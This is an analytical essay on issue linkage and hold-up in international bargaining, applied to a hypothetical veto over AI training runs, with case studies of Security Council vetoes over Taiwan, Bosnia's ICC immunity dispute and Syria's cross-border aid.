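Scholars have long disagreed about whether such linkage is a problem. Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known linkage proposals of their day seemed to be attempts to use veto power or other bargaining strength on one issue as leverage on another. Their own theory was about linkage that benefits both sides, as when governments open their farm markets in return for access for their industrial exports.

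In the example, suppose that the AI agreement fixes all the safety terms and forbids payments, so A has nothing related to AI to offer. B will refuse the run, since approving it would leave B 20 worse off. Now suppose that A can also cancel the arms sale, which would leave A 30 worse off and B 50 better off. If A cancels and B approves, A gets 100 − 30 = 70 and B gets −20 + 50 = 30. Both are better off than with no run, so linkage has produced the kind of agreement Tollison and Willett had in mind.

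The trade looks less generous if B had already promised to approve any run that met the safety terms. In that case, A was entitled to its 100 and had to give up 30 to get it. The model can distinguish mutually beneficial linkage from hold-up only if it specifies what A was entitled to when it built the data centre. The calculation also omits Taiwan, which might have objected too.

Adding an issue can also wreck a deal. *Negotiation Arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) uses a range of international cases to show that extra issues can create room for agreement, give one side a gain at the other's expense, or leave no terms that both would accept. Suppose A would lose 110 by cancelling the arms sale, mostly because its allies would trust it less. A would rather lose the run. If B has made the demand publicly and cannot drop it without embarrassment, each side forgoes the 40 it could have gained from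 a deal about AI alone.

Sebenius also warned that adding issues brings complexity and other drawbacks. Formal models do not show whether linkage is generally worthwhile despite these drawbacks. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) uses a model of trade and cross-border pollution to examine rules that force countries to negotiate several matters together. In the model, such rules made cooperation easier in some cases and had no effect in others.

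### Why dependence may not be enough

Wagner challenged the common view that a state can turn another's economic dependence into political influence. The state can use that dependence to get better economic terms, but once it has the best terms it can get, it can win a political concession only by giving back some of the economic gain. It will do that only if both sides prefer the exchange to bargaining over economic gains alone, and whether they do is unrelated to how dependent one of them is.

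In the case of the compute veto, B can therefore choose how to take its 60. Suppose A can offer concessions on AI, such as slower runs or access to the finished model, and loses exactly as much from them as B gains. If A would lose 50 by cancelling the arms sale and B would gain only 30, the sale stays out of the deal, because A would rather give B another 30 in AI concessions and B would be just as happy.

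Now suppose cancelling the arms sale would leave A worse off by 30 and B better off by 50. Including the cancellation in the bargain raises the joint gain from 80 to 100, so each side gets 50 instead of 40. To reach that split, A cancels the sale and adds AI concessions worth 20. If the training run were worth 1,000 to A, B could extract more, but this would not change whether the arms sale belonged in the bargain.

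Wagner was answering the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that trade gave large countries power over smaller partners that depended on them. One of Hirschman's cases was Nazi Germany, which paid Eastern European countries more than world prices for their exports. This fits Wagner's claim that influence has to be bought, but Hirschman denied that the subsidies were necessary.

Richard Nixon's trade policy also suggests that governments don't always use the leverage they have. Nixon and Henry Kissinger pressed Japan into limiting its textile exports by linking the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong posed a similar threat to American textile makers, and Washington had similar leverage over them. Yet Nixon and Kissinger refused to link security to trade in talks with those governments, despite pressure from inside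 and outside the administration.

A gets little protection from Wagner's argument if B cannot take its gains in AI concessions. MIRI's draft already bans frontier training, for instance, so few large runs would be left to slow down. A might then cancel an arms sale worth 50 to A, even though the cancellation is worth only 30 to B. A would be left with 50 and B with 10, and both would still prefer this to a blocked run. A rule against bargaining over AI could therefore make demands over Taiwan more likely.

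The argument also helps less when leaders disagree about how much a concession gives up. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan a negotiating chip, which suggests that he values them less than much of Congress does. China values their cancellation highly. Wagner's condition requires this kind of wide gap, where a concession matters much more to the side receiving it than to the leader making it.

### Evidence from world trade

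Concessions that governments make because of hold-up are hard to observe, and investments forgone because of it are harder. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, looked for forgone investments in international trade. She defined a political hold-up problem as a state's failure to make a productive investment because the investment would give another state more power to extract political concessions. In the worked example, the forgone investment is A's data centre.

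Carnegie asked where a remedy for hold-up would help most. The World Trade Organization (WTO) limits when a member may restrict trade and helps to enforce those limits. If fear of political demands had been reducing trade, WTO membership should increase trade most between countries with the most to fear from each other. She built a formal model of this argument, tested it on trade data, and found the largest increases between politically dissimilar states, meaning those that differ in power, form of government or alliances.

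That result might only mean that countries on poor terms had more barriers to remove. Two other findings fit hold-up better. Membership increased trade in contract-intensive goods, whose makers depend heavily on agreements with particular suppliers or buyers, and it increased investment in fixed capital, such as factories and machines. Businesses are unlikely to make such commitments if they expect a foreign government to exploit them.

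The study supports the idea that governments and companies invest less when they fear political demands. It does not measure the size of those demands, so it cannot show whether 60 is a realistic concession in the worked example. The WTO is also an imperfect guide to AI agreements because it reduces each member's discretion over trade, whereas a compute veto would give a rival discretion over something valuable. Under MIRI's draft, that rival would also sit on the body that settles disputes.

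In a later book chapter, *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (2015), Carnegie argued that institutions which prevent hold-up in one area push coercion into others. On this view, even if an AI agreement were perfectly protected, China would still press its demands over Taiwan and the United States its demands over rare earths, but by other means. That would still be an improvement for the AI agreement, because a dispute over Taiwan would no longer decide which training runs go ahead.

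### The price of a Security Council vote

Better data exist on the price of a government's consent, though they cover votes rather than vetoes. Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council go to countries that serve for two years and cannot immediately stand again. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) asked in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* whether developing countries received more aid while they held one of these seats. They compared each country's aid during its term with its aid at other times, using records of American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001.

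American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 percent while it was on the UN Security Council, though the plausible range is from about zero to over 150 percent. UN development aid rose by 8 percent, which could be due to chance.

Countries that win a seat might already have been gaining influence, and might have received more aid anyway. To test this, Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council, because a country campaigns for its seat long before it can know whether its term will include a major crisis. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, but their aid rose by almost 170 percent in the third with the most.

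The timing of the aid also looks much more like payment for support while that support was useful than like a response to need. Aid was normal in the year before a country's election to the Council, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell back. If a Council seat had merely drawn attention to a poor country's needs, some of the increase should have lasted.

The typical member received an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in an important year. Some help also seems to have come through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which has had an American director since 1947. Its aid to members rose by 63 percent in important years. Washington also punished Yemen by cutting its aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War.

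The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Because the calculation doesn't work with an aid figure of zero, the main analysis replaces zero with one dollar, so a country that goes from no aid to a modest grant shows an enormous increase. When Kuziemko and Werker left out the years without American aid, the increase in important years dropped to about 40 percent. Members' aid fell by a similar percentage in quiet years, which is hard to explain as payment for votes.

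The aid shows what Washington was willing to pay, but not necessarily what it got. It does not show that the money changed any votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it. Governments also usually avoid calling a vote they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote.

These payments are probably a poor guide to the price of a veto. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so with all five permanent members in favour, Washington needed only four of the ten temporary members. If one asked for too much, Washington could turn to another. It cannot replace a permanent member this way, nor can it replace a keyholder whose signature a training run requires.

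One measure of voting power cited in the study gives each permanent member 19.6 percent of the Council's total and each temporary member less than 0.2 percent. We can't infer from this that a veto would cost a hundred times as much as a vote, because the sample contains no permanent members and a great power is much harder to satisfy with $45 million in aid. But it is more striking that the United States apparently paid for temporary members' support at all, given that they have no veto.

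*Buying Votes and International Organizations* later examined how such payments might be hidden, using data on American aid and International Monetary Fund loans alongside records of how Security Council members voted from 1960 to 2015. It argues that a major power pays a country directly when its own voters approve of that country, and works through an international organisation when they do not. Voters in a state that needed a rival's signature might likewise object to making concessions for it, which would give their government good reason to make them somewhere that nobody would connect with AI.

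## China's use of withheld consent over Taiwan, 1996 to 2024

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can block a non-procedural resolution by voting against it, however many other members vote in favour. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain.

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objects when other governments treat it as a state. In the late 1990s about thirty countries, most of them small, still recognised the government in Taipei instead of Beijing. When three of them needed UN peacekeepers, China could refuse to approve them. In 2024 it tried a weaker version of the same pressure on the United States by breaking off talks about nuclear weapons.

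### Haiti: a smaller mission

UN troops had been in Haiti since March 1995, helping an elected government recover from three years of military rule. The UN Security Council had authorized them to stay until 29 February 1996. Haiti's president, René Préval, asked for an extension because the new police force was inexperienced and short of equipment. Taiwan's vice-president had attended Préval's inauguration earlier in February.

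In 1996, China threatened to veto the renewal of the U.N. mission in Haiti and held it up for days. Diplomats attributed this to China's anger at Haiti and the United States for their overtures to Taiwan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Mission in Haiti Is Extended for Four Months*. Hours before the deadline, all fifteen Security Council members voted for Resolution 1048, which allowed 1,200 troops and 300 police, the most that China would accept. A United Nations (1996) press release described the four-month extension as final.

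Canada sent another 600 to 700 soldiers at its own expense, which brought the force back to the size that planners thought necessary. China had reduced the UN's mission without much reducing the number of foreign troops in Haiti.

Taiwan may not explain the whole cut, since a government with no interest in Taiwan could also have wanted a smaller force. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that the mission had already met its main goals, questioned the need for a large military contingent and welcomed the promise that this extension would be the last. The record of the UN Security Council's *3638th Meeting* (1996) shows that Haiti's ambassador thanked China and Russia together for their understanding.

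China kept up the pressure when a new mission replaced the old one that summer. The Secretary-General recommended starting with 1,200 troops, but the draft resolution provided for 600, according to another United Nations (1996) press release. China objected again in 1997, but its ambassador then let the mission continue without approving it. He said he had no new instructions from Beijing and left the chamber, and the other fourteen members kept 500 troops in Haiti, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Vows Veto of Macedonia Force Renewal* later recounted.

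Despite all this, China seems to have got very little from Haiti, which went on recognising Taiwan. Haiti's one clear retreat came earlier, in 1994, when its diplomats hurried to have President Jean-Bertrand Aristide's mention of Taiwan removed from the transcript of his UN speech, according to Haq (1997), in *The China Veto and the Guatemalan Peace Process*.

### Guatemala: an open demand

The Guatemalan case comes closest to hold-up. On 29 December 1996 the government and the country's guerrillas signed a peace agreement that ended 36 years of war, which had killed more than 100,000 people. Their ceasefire made the UN responsible for verifying compliance, and the plan was for 155 military observers to spend three months overseeing the disarmament of about 3,000 guerrillas. By the time the Security Council considered the plan, the two sides had already committed to a peace that depended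 on the Council's consent.

On 10 January 1997 fourteen Security Council members voted for the mission and China vetoed it. China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, complained that Guatemala had supported Taiwan's campaign to take part in the UN for four years running, and had invited Taiwanese officials to the signing ceremony despite China's warnings. He said China might reconsider if Guatemala removed these "obstacles", and did not criticise the mission itself. Costa Rica's ambassador pointed out that China had accepted the mission's aims and had no objection to the text, according to the record of the Council's *3730th Meeting* (1997). In the bargaining model, this means the mission did China no harm, so any concession China won would be pure gain rather than compensation.

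Guatemala had tried to settle the matter beforehand in meetings with Chinese officials in New York and Geneva. On the day of the vote, its ambassador forwarded a statement from his foreign minister, Eduardo Stein (Martini Herrera, 1997, *Letter dated 10 January 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Guatemala*). Stein wrote that Guatemala respected Resolution 2758, the 1971 decision that gave China's UN seat to Beijing, and that respect for other countries' territorial integrity would guide how it handled Taiwan at the UN in future. He also explained that Guatemala had invited every government with which it had diplomatic relations, without singling out Taiwan.

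Stein's statement was almost a promise, but he did not say that Guatemala would stop sponsoring Taiwan's cause. China voted no that evening. Russia voted in favour, but regretted that the sponsors had hurried to a vote when talks could have continued.

Ten days later, China joined the rest of the UN Security Council in voting for the observers in Resolution 1094. The meeting lasted only twenty minutes (UN Security Council, *3732nd Meeting*, 1997). Qin told the Council that the two governments had found a solution acceptable to both, and Guatemala's ambassador gave special thanks to one unnamed member for its understanding. That day Qin also sent the Council China's position paper, which confirmed an agreement without giving its terms (Qin, *Letter dated 20 January 1997 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 1997).

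### What Guatemala gave up

The best contemporary account of the terms comes from anonymous UN sources. They told Haq that Guatemala had only had to stop raising Taiwan's status in the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. They said it had not had to apologise for the Taiwanese presence at the ceremony or break off relations with Taipei. Two years later the Los Angeles Times wrote only that China had "presumably" received such promises. Inter Press Service, the agency Haq wrote for, was more definite in 1999, reporting that Guatemala had declared it would drop its support for Taiwan's bid. Stein's letter, the nearest thing to a public declaration, did not include that commitment.

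Guatemala's later conduct is stronger evidence. It was one of seven countries behind the UN General Assembly's *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (1993), which asked the Assembly to consider Taiwan's position. In July 1996 its ambassador was one of sixteen diplomats who signed Ouedraogo, Koba and colleagues' *Request for the Inclusion of an Item in the Provisional Agenda* (1996). Guatemala did not sign the request that Ouedraogo, Richards and colleagues (1997) filed under the same title a year later. By September that request had fourteen sponsors, and Guatemala neither joined them nor spoke in the debate, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1997).

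Guatemala's absence from the list fits what Haq's sources had led readers to expect, but it does not prove that there was a deal. The Central African Republic, the Dominican Republic and Saint Lucia had also signed in 1996 and were also absent by September 1997, though China had not recently vetoed a mission to any of them. But Qin had publicly named Guatemala's sponsorship as an obstacle, and ten days of talks had removed the obstacles. A private promise to stop sponsoring the request is by far the most likely explanation.

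If so, Guatemala gave up only a gesture of friendship towards Taiwan that had no realistic chance of changing anything at the UN. The request had failed every year since 1993 in the committee that sets the Assembly's agenda, and it failed again in 1997. In return, Guatemala got the observers, who arrived on 3 March, as the UN Security Council noted in a statement welcoming their deployment.

The veto also had drawbacks for China. A *Washington Post* editorial, which Haq quoted, called it "particularly cynical" because Beijing objected when Washington linked trade to human rights, yet was now linking unrelated issues itself. One UN source told Haq that some countries were threatening to press Taiwan's case harder as a result. The veto does not seem to have deterred many governments from supporting Taiwan, since the number of sponsors fell only from sixteen to fourteen. In the September debate,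 the Solomon Islands' delegate complained that China was using its veto against small states friendly to Taiwan.

### Macedonia: a reason unconnected to Taiwan

Macedonia established diplomatic relations with Taiwan in January 1999. China had warned that it might veto the next renewal of the UN force on Macedonia's frontier if Macedonia did so, according to The Washington Times (2001). The UN had kept soldiers there since 1992 to stop the Balkan wars from spreading, and by 1999 there were about 1,050 of them. In early 1999, Yugoslav forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in neighboring Kosovo.

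China first withdrew its ambassador from Macedonia and broke off relations, as AIM's *UNPREDEP Is Leaving, But NATO Is Here!* (1999) reported from Skopje. On 25 February, China vetoed a six-month extension of UNPREDEP's mandate. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favour and Russia abstained. Without the extension, the mandate ended three days later.

This time Qin did not mention Taiwan when he explained his vote to the Council, according to a United Nations (1999) press release summarising the debate. He argued that Macedonia was stable, that its relations with its neighbours had improved and that the force had met its original goals. He added that the UN was short of money and should spend it where the need was greater, as in Africa. Inter Press Service reported that he called the suggestion that Taiwan had influenced his vote "totally groundless".

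His case had some support. Secretary-General Kofi Annan agreed in his latest report that the fighting in Kosovo had not yet harmed Macedonia and that its relations with Albania had improved. The Council had decided in December 1997 to withdraw the troops the following August, and changed its mind only when the situation in Kosovo deteriorated. Russia also had reservations, but it wanted the force to concentrate on monitoring an arms embargo and did not argue for ending the mission.

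But in the same report, Annan recommended keeping the force for another six months, because peace in Macedonia still depended largely on Kosovo. Less than a month before the vote, he had warned that Kosovo could slide into all-out civil war. The Council had added 300 soldiers to the force the previous July, and the last of them had been in place for only a few weeks. Closing the mission would save about $4 million a month, too little to justify the risk.

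China's stated reasons for the veto were very probably a pretext, though one assembled from real facts. The most telling evidence is its earlier warning to Skopje that recognising Taiwan might mean losing the peacekeepers. If China had judged the force unnecessary, Macedonia's relations with Taiwan would have made no difference to its vote. Macedonia's ambassador also thought the reasons were a pretext, and told the Council that the only opposing vote rested on "bilateral considerations".

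China may have chosen this approach because its frankness in 1997 drew such wide criticism. A requirement to give reasons would not have helped, since Qin gave several.

Macedonia kept its relations with Taiwan until June 2001, more than two years after the peacekeepers left, and then switched back to Beijing. China therefore gained nothing from Macedonia at the time, though it may have warned other governments. Sebenius's point that an added issue can wreck a deal applies here. Every other member of the Council was willing to extend the force or at least let the extension pass, but the force ended because of a dispute over Taiwan, which had nothing to do with the border.

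The consequences for Macedonia's security are harder to judge. NATO troops were already in the country when the UN force ended its mission, and many more soon followed. Within a month NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, and hundreds of thousands of refugees fled into Macedonia. In 2001 ethnic Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian government, and the Washington Times described the veto as having ended the force that had guarded the border. About a thousand peacekeepers probably could not have prevented that conflict. They could report smuggling across the border but had no power to stop and search anyone.

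### The United States: suspended talks

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced that Beijing had suspended discussions about a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. He said that Washington would have to respect China's core interests before the talks could continue. The State Department replied that China was copying Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while it had other disputes with the United States.

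China's pressure did not stop the arms sales. In October 2024 the Biden administration approved nearly $2 billion more in arms for Taiwan, including air defence missiles. The administration left office in January 2025 without announcing that the talks had resumed.

Cancelling a meeting was a much weaker threat than a veto because it did not stop any American weapons programme or leave an expensive facility idle. Washington therefore had little reason to give up an arms sale to get the meeting back. China also had little to lose, since its nuclear arsenal was far smaller than America's and it had long resisted talks that might lead to limits. Beijing may have used Taiwan as a pretext to leave arms control talks it did not want. If so, this was the reverse of the Macedonia case, where Taiwan was the real issue.

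The suspension also did not prevent a narrow agreement on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up much for this agreement or for the understanding on military AI in Shenzhen two years later.

### From peacekeepers to training runs

Neither Guatemala nor Macedonia could do much to retaliate against China, but the United States could. That should make Beijing more cautious about using a compute veto as leverage over Taiwan than it was about vetoing peacekeepers. But Beijing would also gain more from delaying a rival's frontier training run than it did from blocking 155 observers.

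China also rarely used its Security Council veto in those years. The Macedonian vote was only its fifth veto of a resolution, according to *China Vetoes* (Winfield, 1999). However, two of those five vetoes affected countries that had angered Beijing over Taiwan. A government that rarely uses its veto may still use it over the issue it cares about most, and Taiwan is the issue most likely to come up in a dispute with Washington.

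Counting vetoes also misses threats that worked, such as the one China used to shrink the Haitian mission without voting against it. Haq's UN sources suggested that fear of a veto had also helped persuade South Africa to abandon Taiwan in late 1996. They said South Africa wanted to support the Tanzanian diplomat Salim Ahmed Salim for Secretary-General and worried that China would block him. The claim is weak, since South Africa also had strong commercial reasons to switch and China had backed Salim for the same job in 1981. But if it is even partly true, the possibility of a veto won China a far larger concession than either veto it cast.

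The quick compromises over Haiti and Guatemala are only modest grounds for optimism. Guatemala could settle in ten days because China asked for a concession that was easy to make. An American president would find it much harder to cancel a major arms sale to Taiwan quickly or quietly.

China's targets in the 1990s also had substitutes for what it withheld. Canada paid for soldiers in Haiti, NATO was already in Macedonia, and Costa Rica's ambassador expected friendly democracies to send observers to Guatemala if the UN could not. These substitutes limited both the harm China could do and the concessions it could demand. A compute veto strict enough to restrain AI would leave an American developer few substitutes.

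## Renewal votes as leverage: Bosnia in 2002 and Syria from 2014 to 2023

China could end the peacekeeping force in Macedonia with one vote because the force's mandate was about to expire. If the Security Council had authorised the force indefinitely, China would have needed a new resolution to end it, which any other permanent member could have vetoed. A few months later, the Council gave its mission in neighbouring Kosovo an open-ended mandate. Under Resolution 1244, the mission would continue after an initial twelve months unless the Council decided otherwise.

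Most UN peacekeeping mandates expire, as Macedonia's did, and each renewal gives every permanent member a chance to refuse. A member can refuse to renew a mission it has approved many times, over a dispute that did not exist when the mission began. The United States did this in Bosnia in 2002. Russia used renewals to shrink a UN aid operation in Syria and eventually close it.

### Washington's demand over Bosnia

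The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when national courts cannot or will not. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the court, took effect on 1 July 2002. The United States had not ratified the treaty, but the court could still try Americans for crimes committed in a member country. The Bush administration said it feared politically motivated prosecutions of American peacekeepers.

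American diplomats first demanded immunity for peacekeepers in May, when the UN's mission in East Timor needed renewal. They threatened to oppose the renewal without it, but gave way when they found too little support, warning that they would raise the demand again. This chronology comes from the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Compilation of Documents on UN Security Council Resolutions 1422 / 1487* (2004). The Coalition campaigned for the court, but its compilation reprints the successive drafts, which show how the American position changed.

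The next opportunity came within weeks, when the mandate of the UN's 1,500-member police training programme in Bosnia was due to expire on 21 June. The Council extended it by ten days while talks continued. On 30 June the United States vetoed an extension to the end of the year, with thirteen members in favour and Bulgaria abstaining. The resolution would also have renewed the authority of the NATO-led force in Bosnia, where more than 2,000 American troops were serving.

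The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that the veto was not directed at the people of Bosnia. Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the Council that the mandate had ended for reasons unrelated to the mission's work, and the British and Russian ambassadors said much the same, according to a United Nations press release.

Immunity for peacekeepers is more closely related to peacekeeping than Taiwan was to Guatemala's ceasefire. But only 46 American police officers were serving in the UN mission, and France's ambassador, Jean-David Levitte, pointed out that Washington could simply withdraw them. He added that the special tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which already had jurisdiction in Bosnia, had never caused the United States any problems.

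The American proposals also covered every other operation that the UN had set up or authorised. Washington was using the last six months of a police mission in Bosnia to change how a new court would treat American soldiers around the world. This was issue linkage, even if the two issues were close. It also closely resembled hold-up for Bosnia, which had come to depend on the mission and had no say over how the court treated Americans.

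### A European substitute

Immediately after the veto, all fifteen members agreed to extend the mission by three days. On 3 July they extended it again, until 15 July. The United States, which did not want the mission to collapse, voted for both extensions. These let the police keep working while the governments bargained.

The other members also had an alternative. The European Union was due to take over the police work on 1 January 2003, a plan the Council had welcomed in March, before the dispute began. The veto therefore threatened a gap of six months at most. The EU's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, offered to fill it by taking over early (John 2002, *EU Ready to Take Control of UN Bosnia Mission*, Reuters). Britain's ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, said the Council had a contingency resolution for a faster handover (UN News, *Talks to end peacekeeping impasse continue*).

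An early handover would have been awkward. Jacques Klein, the American who led the UN mission, told Reuters that it would be hard for the Europeans to take full control that year. Bosnia was to hold elections on 5 October, and the UN police were important in monitoring how local officers behaved. Norway's ambassador called the European option "second best".

It was still good enough for France to say on 10 July that it would accept the switch if the deadlock continued. That limited what Washington could get by threatening the Bosnian mission alone. But Washington was threatening to shut down peacekeeping missions one by one, and had suggested that it might stop paying its quarter of the peacekeeping budget. South Africa's ambassador listed four more mandates due for renewal that month, in Western Sahara, Lebanon, Georgia and the Prevlaka peninsula in Croatia. Levitte asked who would take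 over in places like Sierra Leone, East Timor and southern Lebanon, where he considered the UN irreplaceable. *Bosnia Mission Mandate in Question, as Security Council Debates Legal Exposure* (United Nations, 2002) records the debate.

A government that has an alternative to one approval can therefore still be exposed to leverage if it will need many others. An American developer might manage without a particular training run, for instance, but its government would still have to consider every later run that needed Beijing's approval.

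On 12 July the Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1422, which asked the ICC not to begin or continue, for twelve months, any case against peacekeepers from countries outside the treaty. The Council renewed the Bosnian missions immediately afterwards. European members defended the deal as the way to save peacekeeping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Granted Immunity for Peacekeepers* (2002).

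### Why the exemption expired

The twelve months came from Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets the Security Council ask the court to put off an investigation or prosecution for a year, and lets the Council renew that request "under the same conditions". Human Rights Watch's *The ICC and the Security Council* (2003) argued that governments had written the article for particular cases and that the Council was misusing it to protect a whole class of people in advance. Even under the American reading, each request lasted only a year.

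American diplomats had tried to avoid this. Under their drafts of 1 and 3 July, the request would have renewed itself every year "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Ending the exemption would then have required a new Council decision, which the United States could have vetoed. Annan objected in a letter to Secretary of State Colin Powell that this would amend the treaty, and other Council members rejected it. On 10 July the Americans replaced automatic renewal with a non-binding statement that the Council intended to renew the request, so each renewal would still need enough votes.

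The United States was thus using the expiry of Bosnia's police mission as leverage while seeking an exemption for itself that would not expire. Negroponte said after the vote that he would have preferred indefinite protection. Instead, the United States would need nine votes and no veto every summer to renew the exemption.

In June 2003 the exemption was renewed with twelve votes, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. France's representative said France had supported the exemption the year before because a vital mission was in danger and because of American concerns, and that both reasons were now in the past. Annan accepted a second year while the court was new, but hoped that renewal would not become "an annual routine", according to a United Nations press release.

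The third attempt failed. The United States circulated its resolution in May 2004, amid international outrage at American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Annan urged the Council to refuse. On 22 June American diplomats offered to settle for one final year, according to the Associated Press' *US Backs Down On War-Crimes Exemption* (2004), and the next day they withdrew the resolution. China's ambassador said the prisoner abuse had changed his government's vote from support to abstention, according to VOA's *US Withdraws UN Resolution Seeking Criminal Court Exemption* (2004).

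RFE/RL (2004) reported that China, France, Germany, Spain and Romania planned to abstain, while Chile and Russia were waiting for instructions. If both had also abstained, the resolution would have had at most eight votes, one too few to pass, and would have failed without a veto.

Washington could have gone back to vetoing missions, but it only hinted that it might contribute less to them. By then it needed the exemption less, because it had spent the two years collecting separate promises of protection from nearly 90 governments. RFE/RL gave those promises as one reason for the retreat.

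The other members had given up little in practice. Annan thought it highly improbable that any peacekeeper would face the court, and the Coalition calculated that no American in a UN mission was then exposed to its jurisdiction. Many governments objected mainly to the principle that the Council could rewrite a treaty. Supporters of the deal could answer that they had conceded that principle for only a year at a time, and events in 2004 largely proved them right. A state that has to make a concession to win a rival's approval could also try to make it temporary, for example by pausing an arms sale instead of cancelling it.

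### Syria: from four crossings to one

During Syria's civil war, opponents of President Bashar al-Assad's government held parts of the north. In July 2014 the Security Council authorised the UN to bring aid into opposition areas through four border crossings without the government's consent. Council members did not trust the government to distribute aid fairly to people living under its opponents.

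The authorisation had to be temporary because China and Russia saw it as an extraordinary exception to Syria's sovereignty. Russia was also Assad's ally. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, says in *In Hindsight* (2023) that the talks became harder from 2017, and that after 2019 most renewals came only after competing drafts, failed votes and vetoes. The table shows what was left of the authorisation after each round.

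| Decision | Crossings | Term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Two | Six months |
| July 2020 | One | Twelve months |
| July 2021 | One | Six months, with six more to follow a report by the Secretary-General |
| July 2022 | One | Six months, with six more only if the Council voted again |
| January 2023 | One | Six months |
| July 2023 | None | No renewal |

The July 2020 talks took six days and four failed drafts. They left only the Bab al-Hawa crossing, on the Turkish border, as Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2020) recounts. The authorization's term doubled at the same time, but the Council never restored a crossing it had dropped. Britain and the United States asked for two more crossings in 2023, and Russia and China opposed them. Each negotiation started from what the last one had left, so Russia could keep its earlier gains without bargaining for them again.

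The 2021 and 2022 terms could both add up to a full year, but in 2021 the second half depended on a report about how openly the UN was delivering aid and how much of it was crossing the front lines. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said this extension would not need another vote, according to the Washington Institute. Russia therefore had no formal opportunity to veto it, and the authorisation ran until July 2022.

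Under the 2022 resolution, extending aid deliveries for a second six months required a separate resolution. Global Issues' *Syria* (2022) reported that France, Britain and the United States abstained in the 2022 vote. The extra vote in January 2023 was one of the smoother ones. Russia did not use it to block the renewal, but aid agencies could not have known it wouldn't when they planned for the winter.

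### What Russia wanted

Russia gave several reasons for limiting the operation, some more closely related to aid than others. Its objection about sovereignty concerned the operation's central purpose, because the Council had created it to deliver aid without Syrian consent. Russia also wanted more aid to travel from government territory across the front lines. This demand concerned delivery too, but it would have given Assad's government control over supplies for areas it was fighting to recover.

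Reconstruction was less closely related to the aid crossings. Russia and China pressed for "early recovery", meaning repairs to basic services and infrastructure in addition to handing out food and medicine. Such repairs can reduce the need for aid, so the demand had some relevance. But how much foreign governments should spend on rebuilding Syria was a separate question from whether trucks could use a particular crossing.

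Western sanctions on Syria were the issue least connected to aid. The United States and the European Union had imposed them, so the Security Council could not lift them. The link to aid was Russia and Syria's argument that the sanctions obstructed humanitarian work. Security Council Report (2020) noted deep disagreement over their effects in the 2020 talks. But in its 2023 draft, Russia asked only for a special report on those effects by 10 December, not for an end to the sanctions.

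Syria is therefore only partly a case of linkage. Most of the bargaining was about who should control the aid, which was the question before the Council. This is like a keyholder using its veto to get a slower training run, rather than to get an arms sale cancelled. The demands over sanctions, and to some extent over reconstruction, went beyond the question of aid. Relations were worse in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine and a failing deal over grain exports, but Security Council Report records no Russian demand about either in these talks.

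### The veto of July 2023

The authorisation was due to expire on 10 July. Switzerland and Brazil, which drafted the resolution, proposed another twelve months, and Russia wanted six. On 6 July the drafters put their text under a silence procedure, in which a text is considered acceptable unless someone objects by a deadline. Russia objected the next day and circulated its own draft.

With hours left, the drafters cut their proposed renewal to nine months. The United Arab Emirates had relayed a different compromise from Russia and Syria, which guaranteed six months and added three more if the Syrian government agreed in writing. The drafters turned it down because they expected most members to reject it. On 11 July thirteen members voted for nine months, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's own resolution then failed with only two votes in favour.

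The two sides were only three months apart on the term's length, for an operation that Thomas-Greenfield said was helping 2.7 million people a month. France's representative objected that a six-month term would have ended in winter and left aid agencies unable to plan. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations* contains the full debate. France's objection applies to AI as well, since a permission that could lapse halfway through a long training run would be worth much less than one that covered the whole run.

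Short extensions kept the Bosnia mission running after the American veto. PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey* reports that Russia refused to allow a short extension for the Syria aid operation. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Council that the operation could close if Russia's draft failed.

Russia had little to lose by taking this position. It provided almost none of the humanitarian money, as France's representative pointed out, and its ally in Damascus could offer a replacement. Assad had already let the UN use two other crossings from Turkey after an earthquake in February. When reporters asked whether Assad would now allow the use of Bab al-Hawa as well, Nebenzia replied, "It's in their hands" (Cyprus Mail's *Russian veto signals end of Turkey based UN aid operation in Syria* (2023)).

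Two days after the veto, Syria gave permission for six months. It required the UN to work "in full cooperation and coordination" with the government and to avoid contact with groups that Damascus called terrorists. It also wanted the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent to supervise distribution. The UN's humanitarian office said the permission could provide a legal basis for deliveries, but objected to the conditions. It said that aid workers had to talk to whoever controlled the area, and that neither the Red Cross nor the Red Crescent was present there.

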